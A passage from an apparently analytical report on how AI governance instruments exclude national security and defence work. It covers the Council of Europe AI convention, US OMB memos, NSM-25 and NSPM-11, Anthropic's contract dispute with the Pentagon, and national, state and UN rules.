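The final clause most resembles Option A, with changes that mostly favour governments. The drafters dropped the word "essential". Activities no longer have to "protect" security interests and need only be "related to" their protection. The change with the greatest legal effect was from "if" to "with the understanding that". Under Option A, a surveillance programme that violated human rights would have lost its exemption from the convention. Under the final text, the programme would still violate human rights law, but it is doubtful whether it would lose its exemption. A lawyer could argue that the new wording still sets a condition, but would have to explain why the drafters replaced "if", which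 plainly set one.

The drafters rejected the self-judging language of Option B, so a government's claim that an activity relates to national security is not formally conclusive, although the convention has no court of its own to review that claim. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly proposed tightening the clause further, with amendments limiting states' ability to restrict the convention's application on security grounds. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention with the broad wording on 17 May 2024.

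The national security exclusion widened as the treaty's obligations became weaker. The first draft would have banned a technique that intelligence services use, with no exemption for them. The final treaty mostly lets states choose how to apply general principles, yet it exempts security work from all of those principles.

### Who wanted the exclusion

Stoyanova found that the public documents from the committee's ten plenary sessions do not show individual states' positions, and the group that drafted the text met in confidence. The United States had asked for closed drafting to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to press reports cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The December draft does not attribute any of the four options to a country.

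The best evidence points to the EU. Before governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate in November 2022, a paper from the Council of the EU set out possible negotiating instructions. Under one version, the Commission would seek a convention with the same scope as the proposed AI Act. The paper said the convention should therefore not address national security, "contrary to what is provided for in the zero draft". Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* later reported that the Commission supported excluding AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with EU law.

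Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct the talks. At first the Commission did not know how far its authority extended, because member states were still arguing about security in the AI Act. Once they had agreed on a broad exclusion in the Act, the Commission had no mandate to bring national security into the convention. The governments that had widened the exclusion, led by France, had in effect also decided what the EU would accept in the treaty.

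According to Hoxtell, American officials argued that the convention should cover national security, partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security agencies. They also thought that states with good human rights records should not set an example by exempting themselves. The United States conceded when the EU "and other states", which Hoxtell does not name, would not change their position.

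Many people would expect the opposite of the world's largest military power, and this account deserves some caution. The American part rests on two interviews, and officials have an interest in remembering their side as the more principled one. The European part is better supported, by both the Council of the EU's paper and the press reporting. It also fits the sequence of drafts, since the security exclusion first appears among the options in December 2023, the month EU legislators agreed on the AI Act.

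The United States' main demand was that binding rules cover only government use of AI and firms acting on a government's behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. That campaign is why parties now have a choice over the private sector. Hoxtell does not record any of those three countries pressing for the security exclusion, and Japan's early comments questioned whether such lines were workable. There is no comparable evidence about the other non-European negotiators, such as Israel and Australia.

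### Was the exclusion necessary?

Critics argued that a blanket exclusion was unnecessary because the European Convention on Human Rights already covered national security in its limitation clauses. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude in judging whether a restriction is necessary, but ECNL (2023), writing for international non-governmental organisations, stressed that this latitude does not amount to "blanket exceptions". Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and five other groups endorsed the position ECNL published.

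Babická and Giacomin add that the Strasbourg court has long experience of weighing security against rights, particularly in terrorism cases, though they concede that it has been inconsistent in how much latitude it allows. They worry that governments will treat the exclusion as permission to avoid scrutiny. The critics are right that an exclusion was legally unnecessary. Neither the June 2022 draft nor the July 2023 draft contained one, and the second would have added nothing to security agencies' existing human rights duties.

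Defenders can reply that if the exclusion is unnecessary, it is also fairly harmless. Article 3(2) refers to human rights law, and the Explanatory Report states that excluded activities must comply with it. Someone unlawfully monitored by an intelligence service in France or Norway can still bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights, whether or not the service used AI. Hoxtell counts the human rights wording as a victory for civil society groups. That seems generous, since every option in the December draft already referred to international law and three of the four made compliance an explicit condition.

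The reply is correct about existing rights but leaves out the duties that the AI convention adds. A party does not have to assess the risks of an AI system its intelligence service uses, keep records of how the system affects people or submit it to the convention's oversight arrangements. These duties matter most for secret systems, which the people affected can rarely challenge. Under a limitation clause, the government could often have withheld notice from someone the system wrongly flagged as a threat, but it might still have had to check beforehand how often the system made such mistakes.

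The exclusion also matters more in signatories outside Europe, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, where people have no access to the European Court of Human Rights. For those countries, "applicable international law" means the other treaties they have accepted, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

### Status in late 2026

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. According to Eunews (2024), it then takes effect on the first day of the month after another three months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five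 but not the three required from member states.

Even if four more parties had ratified the convention the day after the database recorded that status, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so the websites that describe it as already in force are wrong.

The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and, most recently, Albania, which signed in June 2026. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member countries, so they are not listed separately. Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". None of the three opted in its declaration to apply the convention to national security work.

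### The defence-ministry case

Suppose the country in the running example has ratified the convention, and the convention has entered into force. While the company trains its general-purpose model, the research exclusion applies unless the company tests the model in a way that could affect people's rights. Once the company releases the model, the state must address the risks it poses, including those that arose during development. How strictly the state does so depends on its declaration about private companies. Norway would apply the full set of principles, whereas Ukraine could rely on other measures, which the Explanatory Report says may include voluntary ones.

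The sale to the defence ministry could fall under either of two exclusions. If the ministry wants the model for military intelligence, the sale is arguably a matter relating to national defence and wholly outside the convention. If it wants the model for counter-terrorism, the national security clause fits better, and the state may choose whether to apply the convention. Other human rights law still binds the ministry in both cases, but only the national security clause restates that duty. This gives a government that wants to avoid the restatement some reason to classify the work as defence. Neither exclusion affects the company's sales of the same model to hospitals or banks.

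The ministry's fine-tuning has the same status under the convention as its intelligence work. The Explanatory Report lists fine-tuning among the activities in a system's lifecycle, so the exclusion can cover that stage while the original model remains under the convention.

When the police take over the system for ordinary criminal investigations, the convention applies in full, because the police are a public authority. The report notes that the lifecycle may "start all over again" after a substantial change in a system's intended use, and a move from intelligence to policing is such a change. The state must then ensure that the risks to human rights are assessed and that people significantly affected by the system can obtain information and challenge decisions.

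Under the AI Act, the police themselves must bring the system into compliance, even if the ministry will not release its records. The convention places the duty on the state, which controls both bodies and cannot easily use one's refusal to help the other as an excuse. But Article 3 does not require the ministry to document its fine-tuning while that work is exempt, and the Explanatory Report's rule that released systems must comply in their design and development appears only in its comments on research. The state may therefore have to reassess the system from the beginning. If the police use it against suspected terrorists, the government could instead invoke national security and not apply the convention at all.

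## United States federal policy on AI in national security

The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention but has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Its federal AI policy consists largely of instructions from the president and his staff to government agencies. Civilian agencies follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which also oversees how agencies manage technology. Those memoranda exclude national security systems, which the president covers in separate instructions. The AI Act and the convention also exclude national security, but they rely on other law to fill the gap, whereas in the United States the executive branch writes both the exclusion and the rules that replace it.

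### The exclusion in the civilian rules

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), an OMB memo usually called M-24-10, set detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI. A year later, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced them with rules that put more weight on rapid adoption. Both memos contain the same exclusion for AI "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system.

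An agency that relies on this sentence avoids substantial requirements under M-25-21, which is strictest about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil liberties. If the system cannot meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only in writing, and the waiver must be recertified every year, reported to OMB within 30 days and normally summarized publicly.

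Congress defined "national security system" in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The term covers government information systems, including those run by contractors, whose use involves intelligence, national security codes, command of military forces or weapons. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel management. A system also qualifies if the agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information. The American test depends mostly on what a system does, but secrecy alone can qualify a system, which it cannot do under the AI Act.

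M-25-21 excludes AI only when it is part of a national security system, so the same model can be exempt in one office and covered in another. The Pentagon is subject to the memo, so an AI tool that screens its job applicants would normally have to follow the civilian rules. The convention's broader defence exclusion could arguably exempt that tool.

M-25-21 gives intelligence agencies a broader exemption, excusing them from the minimum practices for high-impact AI whether or not a national security system is involved. It still encourages them to follow those practices. Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon also do not have to publish the annual inventory of AI uses that other agencies produce. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list a use when in doubt, unless an exclusion applies. M-24-10 had partly made up for the missing inventories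 by requiring yearly totals for covered uses that agencies did not list individually, including the Pentagon's. The inventory rules in M-25-21 contain no such requirement.

M-25-21 also changed a footnote in M-24-10, which stated that the rules applied when an agency used AI to carry out "an enforcement or national security action". The new footnote mentions only enforcement. The main exclusion is the same in both memos, so the practical effect may be small, but the older footnote was the clearest support for the view that the civilian rules still covered national security work on an ordinary computer system.

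M-24-10's exclusion of national security systems drew objections before the memo took effect. OMB's response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), says commenters feared that agencies would exempt systems with only a trivial national security purpose, including some used in policing and immigration. Commenters also asked how dual-use systems would be treated. OMB replied that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed it to leave out national security systems and had promised a separate memorandum for them. It added that Congress had excluded the intelligence agencies from the Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws behind the guidance, and had exempted the Pentagon from that law's inventory. OMB also said that agencies do not designate national security systems lightly, because the law limits the grounds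 for doing so and the designation brings strict cybersecurity controls.

The cybersecurity burden probably deters some casual use of the label, but it does not settle the question about dual-use systems, which OMB left open. Congress did not require the whole exclusion, since the part covering all national security systems came from President Biden's order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but M-25-21 kept the exclusion.

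### Biden's replacement rules

Biden signed the promised memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained most of the rules for agencies. It applied much of M-24-10's method to the systems M-24-10 had left out.

The framework first banned some uses of AI outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. AI could not make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and a human had to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the other bans, such as the one on unlawful discrimination, mostly repeated existing law.

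The tier below the bans covered high-impact uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to decide how to treat them. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems in realistic conditions, train operators, monitor performance and maintain human oversight. They also had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses. Chief AI officers could waive particular safeguards in writing. In treaty terms, this worked more like a limitation clause than a scope exclusion, because an agency had to give a reason for departing from a safeguard.

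NSM-25 also covered the testing of frontier models before any security agency bought them. It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the main contact for companies willing to have the government test their models. The institute was to check for dangers such as a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Companies took part voluntarily, so the institute could not demand access to a model or delay its release.

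### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House said NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. A month earlier, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks.

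The new memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building or customising systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

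Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing to confirm it. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for how their organisations use AI. It also forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little because it covers only what other rules already forbid. The ban on ideological bias could forbid more than existing rules do, but the memorandum does not define "ideological bias".

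A rule about suppliers, which falls under assurance, has attracted the most attention. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has the capability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that military personnel depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule concerns what a company could do, a supplier's promise never to use a remote off-switch would not be enough.

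The rule is less clear about limits on use. A contract clause does not physically prevent anyone from using a model, but training the model to refuse certain requests arguably does. An agency could object that such refusals "prevent use", while the company could reply that it has disabled nothing and is supplying the product the agency agreed to buy.

To enforce these policies, the memorandum requires the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers work as a subcontractor, and it applies only as far as the law permits. Agencies can end a contract for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

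Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where they need a particular company, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 has no rule against renewing these waivers. They let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, whereas waivers under M-25-21 and Biden's framework excused an agency from a safeguard.

The memorandum left much of the detail for later, giving the government 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a classified annex on sensitive matters, a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a policy for governing AI in national security systems. It assigned the policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as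 M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate".

That qualification leaves the drafters a lot of freedom. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which covers cybersecurity, sets requirements for national security systems that match or exceed those for other federal systems. NSPM-11 contains no such minimum for AI, so the new policy could copy most of M-25-21 or almost none of it.

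### Continuity or lost guardrails?

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on Biden's policies. Horowitz found "more continuity than change", noting that both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI and that the Pentagon already expected to revise its weapons directive. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, also saw no dramatic break and approved of the emphasis on testing and controllability.

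The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Biden's framework set out which uses of AI agencies should avoid and what they should do before starting a risky one, whereas NSPM-11 calls on them to respect civil liberties but gives little guidance on how. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy law also protect many noncitizens in the United States.

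Horowitz makes a good case, mostly about aims, and his part in the policies that Trump replaced makes it more credible. But EPIC's description of the public rules is more accurate. Rescinding NSM-25 "and associated guidance" removed a published list of banned uses and a set of required checks, and NSPM-11 contains neither. The loss is smaller than it would seem from the number of deleted provisions, because some of the old bans only repeated the law and the Pentagon's own directives remain in force until it changes them.

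Horowitz's conclusion depends heavily on how the government carries out the memorandum, and he doubted whether people would trust this White House to do it responsibly. A governance policy close to M-25-21 would restore much of what EPIC wants back.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, pointed out that NSPM-11 also changes the government's approach to testing frontier models. Biden's approach sent models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and sought shared international norms. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies, with a dedicated test range, and makes assurance a term of their contracts. Because the Pentagon is a large customer, it may get more access to a model than a civilian institute could get by asking. But it will test mainly for its own needs, and a model that does exactly what a commander wants can still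 be dangerous when someone else uses it.

### The overdue documents

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the government appears to have published neither the governance policy nor the revised weapons directive. It may have circulated either one internally. Outsiders could not expect to see the annex, which is classified.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, still seems to be the current public version of the directive. It updated a 2012 directive and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in weapons with autonomous functions. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

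A defence official put it more strongly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive also covers less than many people assume. Software that helps staff identify targets, as Claude and ChatGPT can, is not itself a weapon system, so the directive does little to govern one of the military's main uses of frontier AI.

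Little in the public record indicates why the revision is delayed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and called for an update to the definitions. Shanahan had told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a thorough rewrite, so the delay might reflect an ambitious revision, though it might equally reflect ordinary bureaucratic slowness.

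Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that Pentagon officials want a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons to begin operating by October 2027.

The older rules also have problems. M-25-21 excluded national security systems and referred agencies to existing guidelines for them, including the Pentagon's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. It did not mention NSM-25, which was then still in force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the executive branch, examined progress on the Pathway in October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that 29 of the Pathway's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February,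 and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some projects also departed from those guidelines. The GAO's findings are evidence against the idea that an excluded area will regulate itself well. But the public knows about these failures because the GAO, which audits for Congress, could investigate them. OMB's exclusion removes only OMB's own rules, so the Pentagon is still subject to outside scrutiny.

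### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where civilian AI rules don't apply, a supplier's contract can become one of the few outside limits on how an agency uses AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model the government authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

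Nguyen traces the conflict to Anthropic's refusal to drop those two limits. Breaking Defense's account begins in February 2026, when the company questioned Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration then moved to cancel Anthropic's federal contracts and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the decision in two parallel lawsuits.

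In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

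Most of the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the dispute had shaped NSPM-11. Shanahan suggested that if the administration lost in court, it could use the memorandum to try cancelling the contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, doubted that this would work and saw the memorandum as preparation for future disputes. She stressed that its effect would depend on the clauses officials write into individual contracts. The memorandum's waiver process also allows for the government's continuing need for Anthropic, because it could cover the National Security Agency's reported use of the company's Claude Mythos model.

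The government's concern about control is reasonable. An army cannot plan around a tool that its supplier might switch off during an operation, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how to fight a war. But a ban on remote off-switches would address the risk of a shutdown while still letting a company agree in advance to supply its model only for certain work. Nguyen similarly distinguishes controlling a system from deciding what it may do. NSPM-11 settles the question of control in the government's favour, but leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what the system may do. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide.

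The order of events supports Anthropic's decision to seek limits in a contract. When the dispute began, NSM-25 was still in force and its framework already barred some surveillance based solely on people's exercise of their rights, so an official could have argued that the contractual limits were partly unnecessary. A few months later, the president rescinded the framework on his own authority. He could not have removed limits from a contract without ending it or getting the company to agree to a change.

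Contract terms are a poor substitute for law because a company can relax them for a better deal, and they bind only that company's customers. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, so it could lose one without giving up the uses that company had refused to support.

### Rules that a president can withdraw

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. M-24-10 lasted about a year and NSM-25 about 19 months. The directive on autonomous weapons has lasted longer, but the Pentagon issues it and can rewrite it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to review their national security guidance every year, and another president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced NSM-25. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it expressly creates no legal rights against the government. They would have to rely on the Constitution or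 a statute.

A classified annex might tighten the public rules or add exceptions to them, and outsiders could not tell. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so this secrecy did not start with Trump, but the published framework let the public compare an agency's known conduct with a list of banned uses. Under NSPM-11, waivers for suppliers go to presidential advisers and, unlike civilian waivers, do not require a published summary.

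Executive rules have advantages. While Biden's framework was in force, it gave American security agencies more detailed public instructions on AI than the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention gave their European counterparts. Presidents can also revise such rules quickly. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that AI policy could be out of date within six months, which is a fair objection to writing technical tests into a statute.

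The objection is weaker against a few basic prohibitions, which do not become obsolete when a new model comes out. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June 2026, would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States. Both provisions resemble bans in Biden's framework. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, without defining them, and make the Pentagon report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress. Horowitz and Nguyen both want Congress to legislate. A statute could still contain waivers, but a president could not repeal it by memorandum.

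Foreign governments can read a published policy to learn what the United States currently permits its security agencies to do with AI, but they cannot count on the policy lasting beyond the next election, or even through the current president's term.

### The defence-ministry case

In the American version of the running example, the defence ministry is the Pentagon. OMB's memoranda do not apply while the company trains a general-purpose model for sale to the public, because they cover only AI developed, used or acquired by or on behalf of federal agencies. Some state laws on frontier AI may apply to the company.

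When the Pentagon buys the model for intelligence work, M-25-21 does not apply because the model will be used in a national security system. NSPM-11 applies instead, mainly through the contract. The company must not keep the ability to disable the Pentagon's copy, and it needs approval for any material change, which could include fixing a dangerous flaw discovered after the sale. If the company insists on limits to how the Pentagon may use the model, it could eventually lose its contracts. M-25-21 still applies if the Department of Veterans Affairs uses the same model to help decide disability claims.

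The Pentagon's fine-tuning is also outside the civilian rules. Biden's framework would have required a risk assessment and realistic testing for high-impact uses. NSPM-11 still requires testing, but the government has not published the policy that should set out how agencies must govern such systems.

When police take over a military AI system, the rules that apply depend on which police force it is. OMB's memoranda cover only federal agencies, so a city police department would answer to state and local law. A federal force such as the US Marshals Service would normally have to follow M-25-21 and, for a high-impact use, test the system and assess its effects before using it. If the agency lacks access to the model or its data, M-25-21 lets it test by submitting queries and studying the answers. The AI Act does not clearly give European police this option when a ministry withholds its records.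 The marshals would still have to summarise the data behind the system in their impact assessment. If the Pentagon kept its fine-tuning data secret, their chief AI officer might have to waive that requirement in writing.

Classification could also keep the system exempt after the transfer. If the fine-tuned model is itself classified and the marshals protect the system at all times under the procedures for classified information, the system meets the statutory definition of a national security system, even when they use it to find ordinary fugitives. The AI Act's exemption would end with the move to police work, but the American exemption might last until the government declassified the model.

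## The view that future agreements will copy the exclusions

The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States wrote their AI rules for different purposes and by different procedures, yet all three exclude national security work. This pattern supports the forecast that governments will also exclude it from any agreement on frontier AI. The main evidence for the forecast is that the exclusion keeps recurring, and the examples extend well beyond these three.

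### Four national laws

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and the Act took effect in January 2026. Article 4(2) exempts AI for national defence or national security and leaves a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. English versions of the clause differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes the exempt systems as "developed and deployed" exclusively for these purposes, while a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, has "developed or used". An army that bought an ordinary chatbot and used it only for defence would be exempt under the "developed or used" wording but not under "developed and deployed", because nobody developed the chatbot solely for defence.

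The Korean law is especially relevant to frontier AI because it regulates very large systems as well as risky uses. Under Article 32, companies whose systems are trained with more than a set amount of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the science ministry. Article 4(2) exempts defence and security AI from this duty and the rest of the Act. A frontier AI agreement might well contain a duty similar to the one in Article 32.

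Vietnam's law came a year later and took effect in March 2026. The English text of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes AI activities that "exclusively serve the purposes of national defence, security and cipher". "Cipher" refers to government cryptography, which Vietnam has covered in a separate statute since 2011. The law defines AI activities to include research and development, so the exclusion covers a military model from the start of its development.

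Italy has passed its own AI law alongside the AI Act, which already applies there. *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), the official text, sets principles for AI systems and models. Article 6 excludes national security work by the intelligence services, defence work by the armed forces, and some work by the national cybersecurity agency and the police. These bodies must still respect the rights in Italy's constitution.

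The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 has the narrowest exclusion of the four. It exempts AI that its makers and users intend solely for national defence and does not mention national security, so Brazil's civilian intelligence agency would struggle to rely on the exclusion.

| Law or bill | Excluded work | Main test | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) | National defence and national security | Exclusive purpose | A presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies |
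| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 6 | National security, defence, and some cybersecurity and police work | Purpose, combined with a list of state bodies | Constitutional rights still apply |
| Vietnam, Law 134/2025, Article 1(2) | National defence, security and cipher | Exclusive purpose | Names government cryptography |
| Brazil, Senate bill, Article 1 | National defence | Exclusive purpose | Does not mention national security |

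All four exclude defence, but they differ on intelligence work, policing and who decides what qualifies. A forecast that future agreements will contain some exclusion is therefore safer than a forecast of its wording.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, is the broadest survey of such laws, but it adds less evidence than its size suggests. It reports that exclusions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", which includes Brazil and South Korea, but gives no count. Schwab and her co-authors deliberately left out defence and national security instruments. Governments often keep these secret, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule does not exist or is unpublished.

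The survey also shows that the rules would have required little of the excluded agencies in most countries. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Governments have thus mostly exempted their armies from light rules about uses, and those exemptions are weaker evidence of what governments would exempt from an agreement restricting which models anyone may build.

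### American state laws on frontier developers

American state laws are a closer comparison, because some regulate the companies that build the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no general exclusion for military models, so selling to the Pentagon does not exempt a developer.

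SB 53 does defer to the federal government on some points. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer may remove details from its published documents to protect national security, but it must describe and justify the omission as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

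The rule on omissions resembles a limitation clause, since the company must still publish and must explain any departure from that duty. The contract rule could free companies from more of the law than its narrow wording suggests. The Pentagon drafts its own contracts, and a secrecy term in one could override a duty to report an incident to California. The word "strictly" presumably limits the rule to cases where a company cannot obey both the law and the contract, so inconvenience would not be enough.

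New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). As the legislature first passed it, the Act let developers omit from their published safety plans any information whose release federal law controls. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will gain no right to see classified material, because federal rules control access to it.

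These laws are mixed evidence for the forecast. California regulated frontier developers without a scope exclusion for defence, which suggests that such a law can work with narrower provisions. But California also had less need for an exclusion, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme and prevents states from directly regulating federal operations, including the Pentagon's own use of a model. The parties to an international agreement would have no such protection unless they wrote it into the text.

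### The "non-military domain" at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first broad resolution on AI, a US-led text on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It covers only AI systems in the "non-military domain". A Chinese-led resolution that July, on helping countries build their capacity to develop and use AI, had the same limit. The two leading AI powers disagree about much else in AI governance, so their use of the same limit is good evidence that it is easy to accept.

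The General Assembly used the boundary again in August 2025, when it limited the mandates of two new bodies to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. If a worldwide frontier AI agreement grew out of this work, its negotiators would start with scientific advice and political discussions that had excluded military AI.

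The UN's "non-military" wording exempts less than a national security exclusion would. On an ordinary reading, it leaves out armed forces but still covers civilian intelligence agencies and the police. The American National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, while its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the foreign secretary. If the exemption depended on who uses a system, a treaty with the UN wording could exempt one agency and cover the other even if both used the same model for the same work. Governments that wanted to protect intelligence work would have to add to the UN wording, as the EU's member states added national security to the Commission's original military exclusion.

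General Assembly resolutions are also not binding, so their limits define what a discussion covers and don't release anyone from a legal duty. The limit need not keep the panel away from security questions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) discusses the panel as part of efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security. The panel could presumably examine whether a commercial model would help someone attack a power grid, although it could not examine an army's own system for such an attack.

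Part of the explanation is how the UN divides its work. The General Assembly sends disarmament and international security to its First Committee, and diplomats who specialise in development do not usually handle them. A resolution on AI for sustainable development would probably have left out weapons even if no defence ministry had asked for the exclusion.

### The separate talks on military AI

Supporters of an exclusion can argue that military AI has its own negotiations. The oldest of these are about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A group of government experts has led this work since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

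The group has agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Many governments support banning weapons that cannot comply with that law and restricting the rest. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. At the end of 2025, Bruun and colleagues found deep disagreement on what the group's work should cover, what existing law already requires and whether new rules are necessary.

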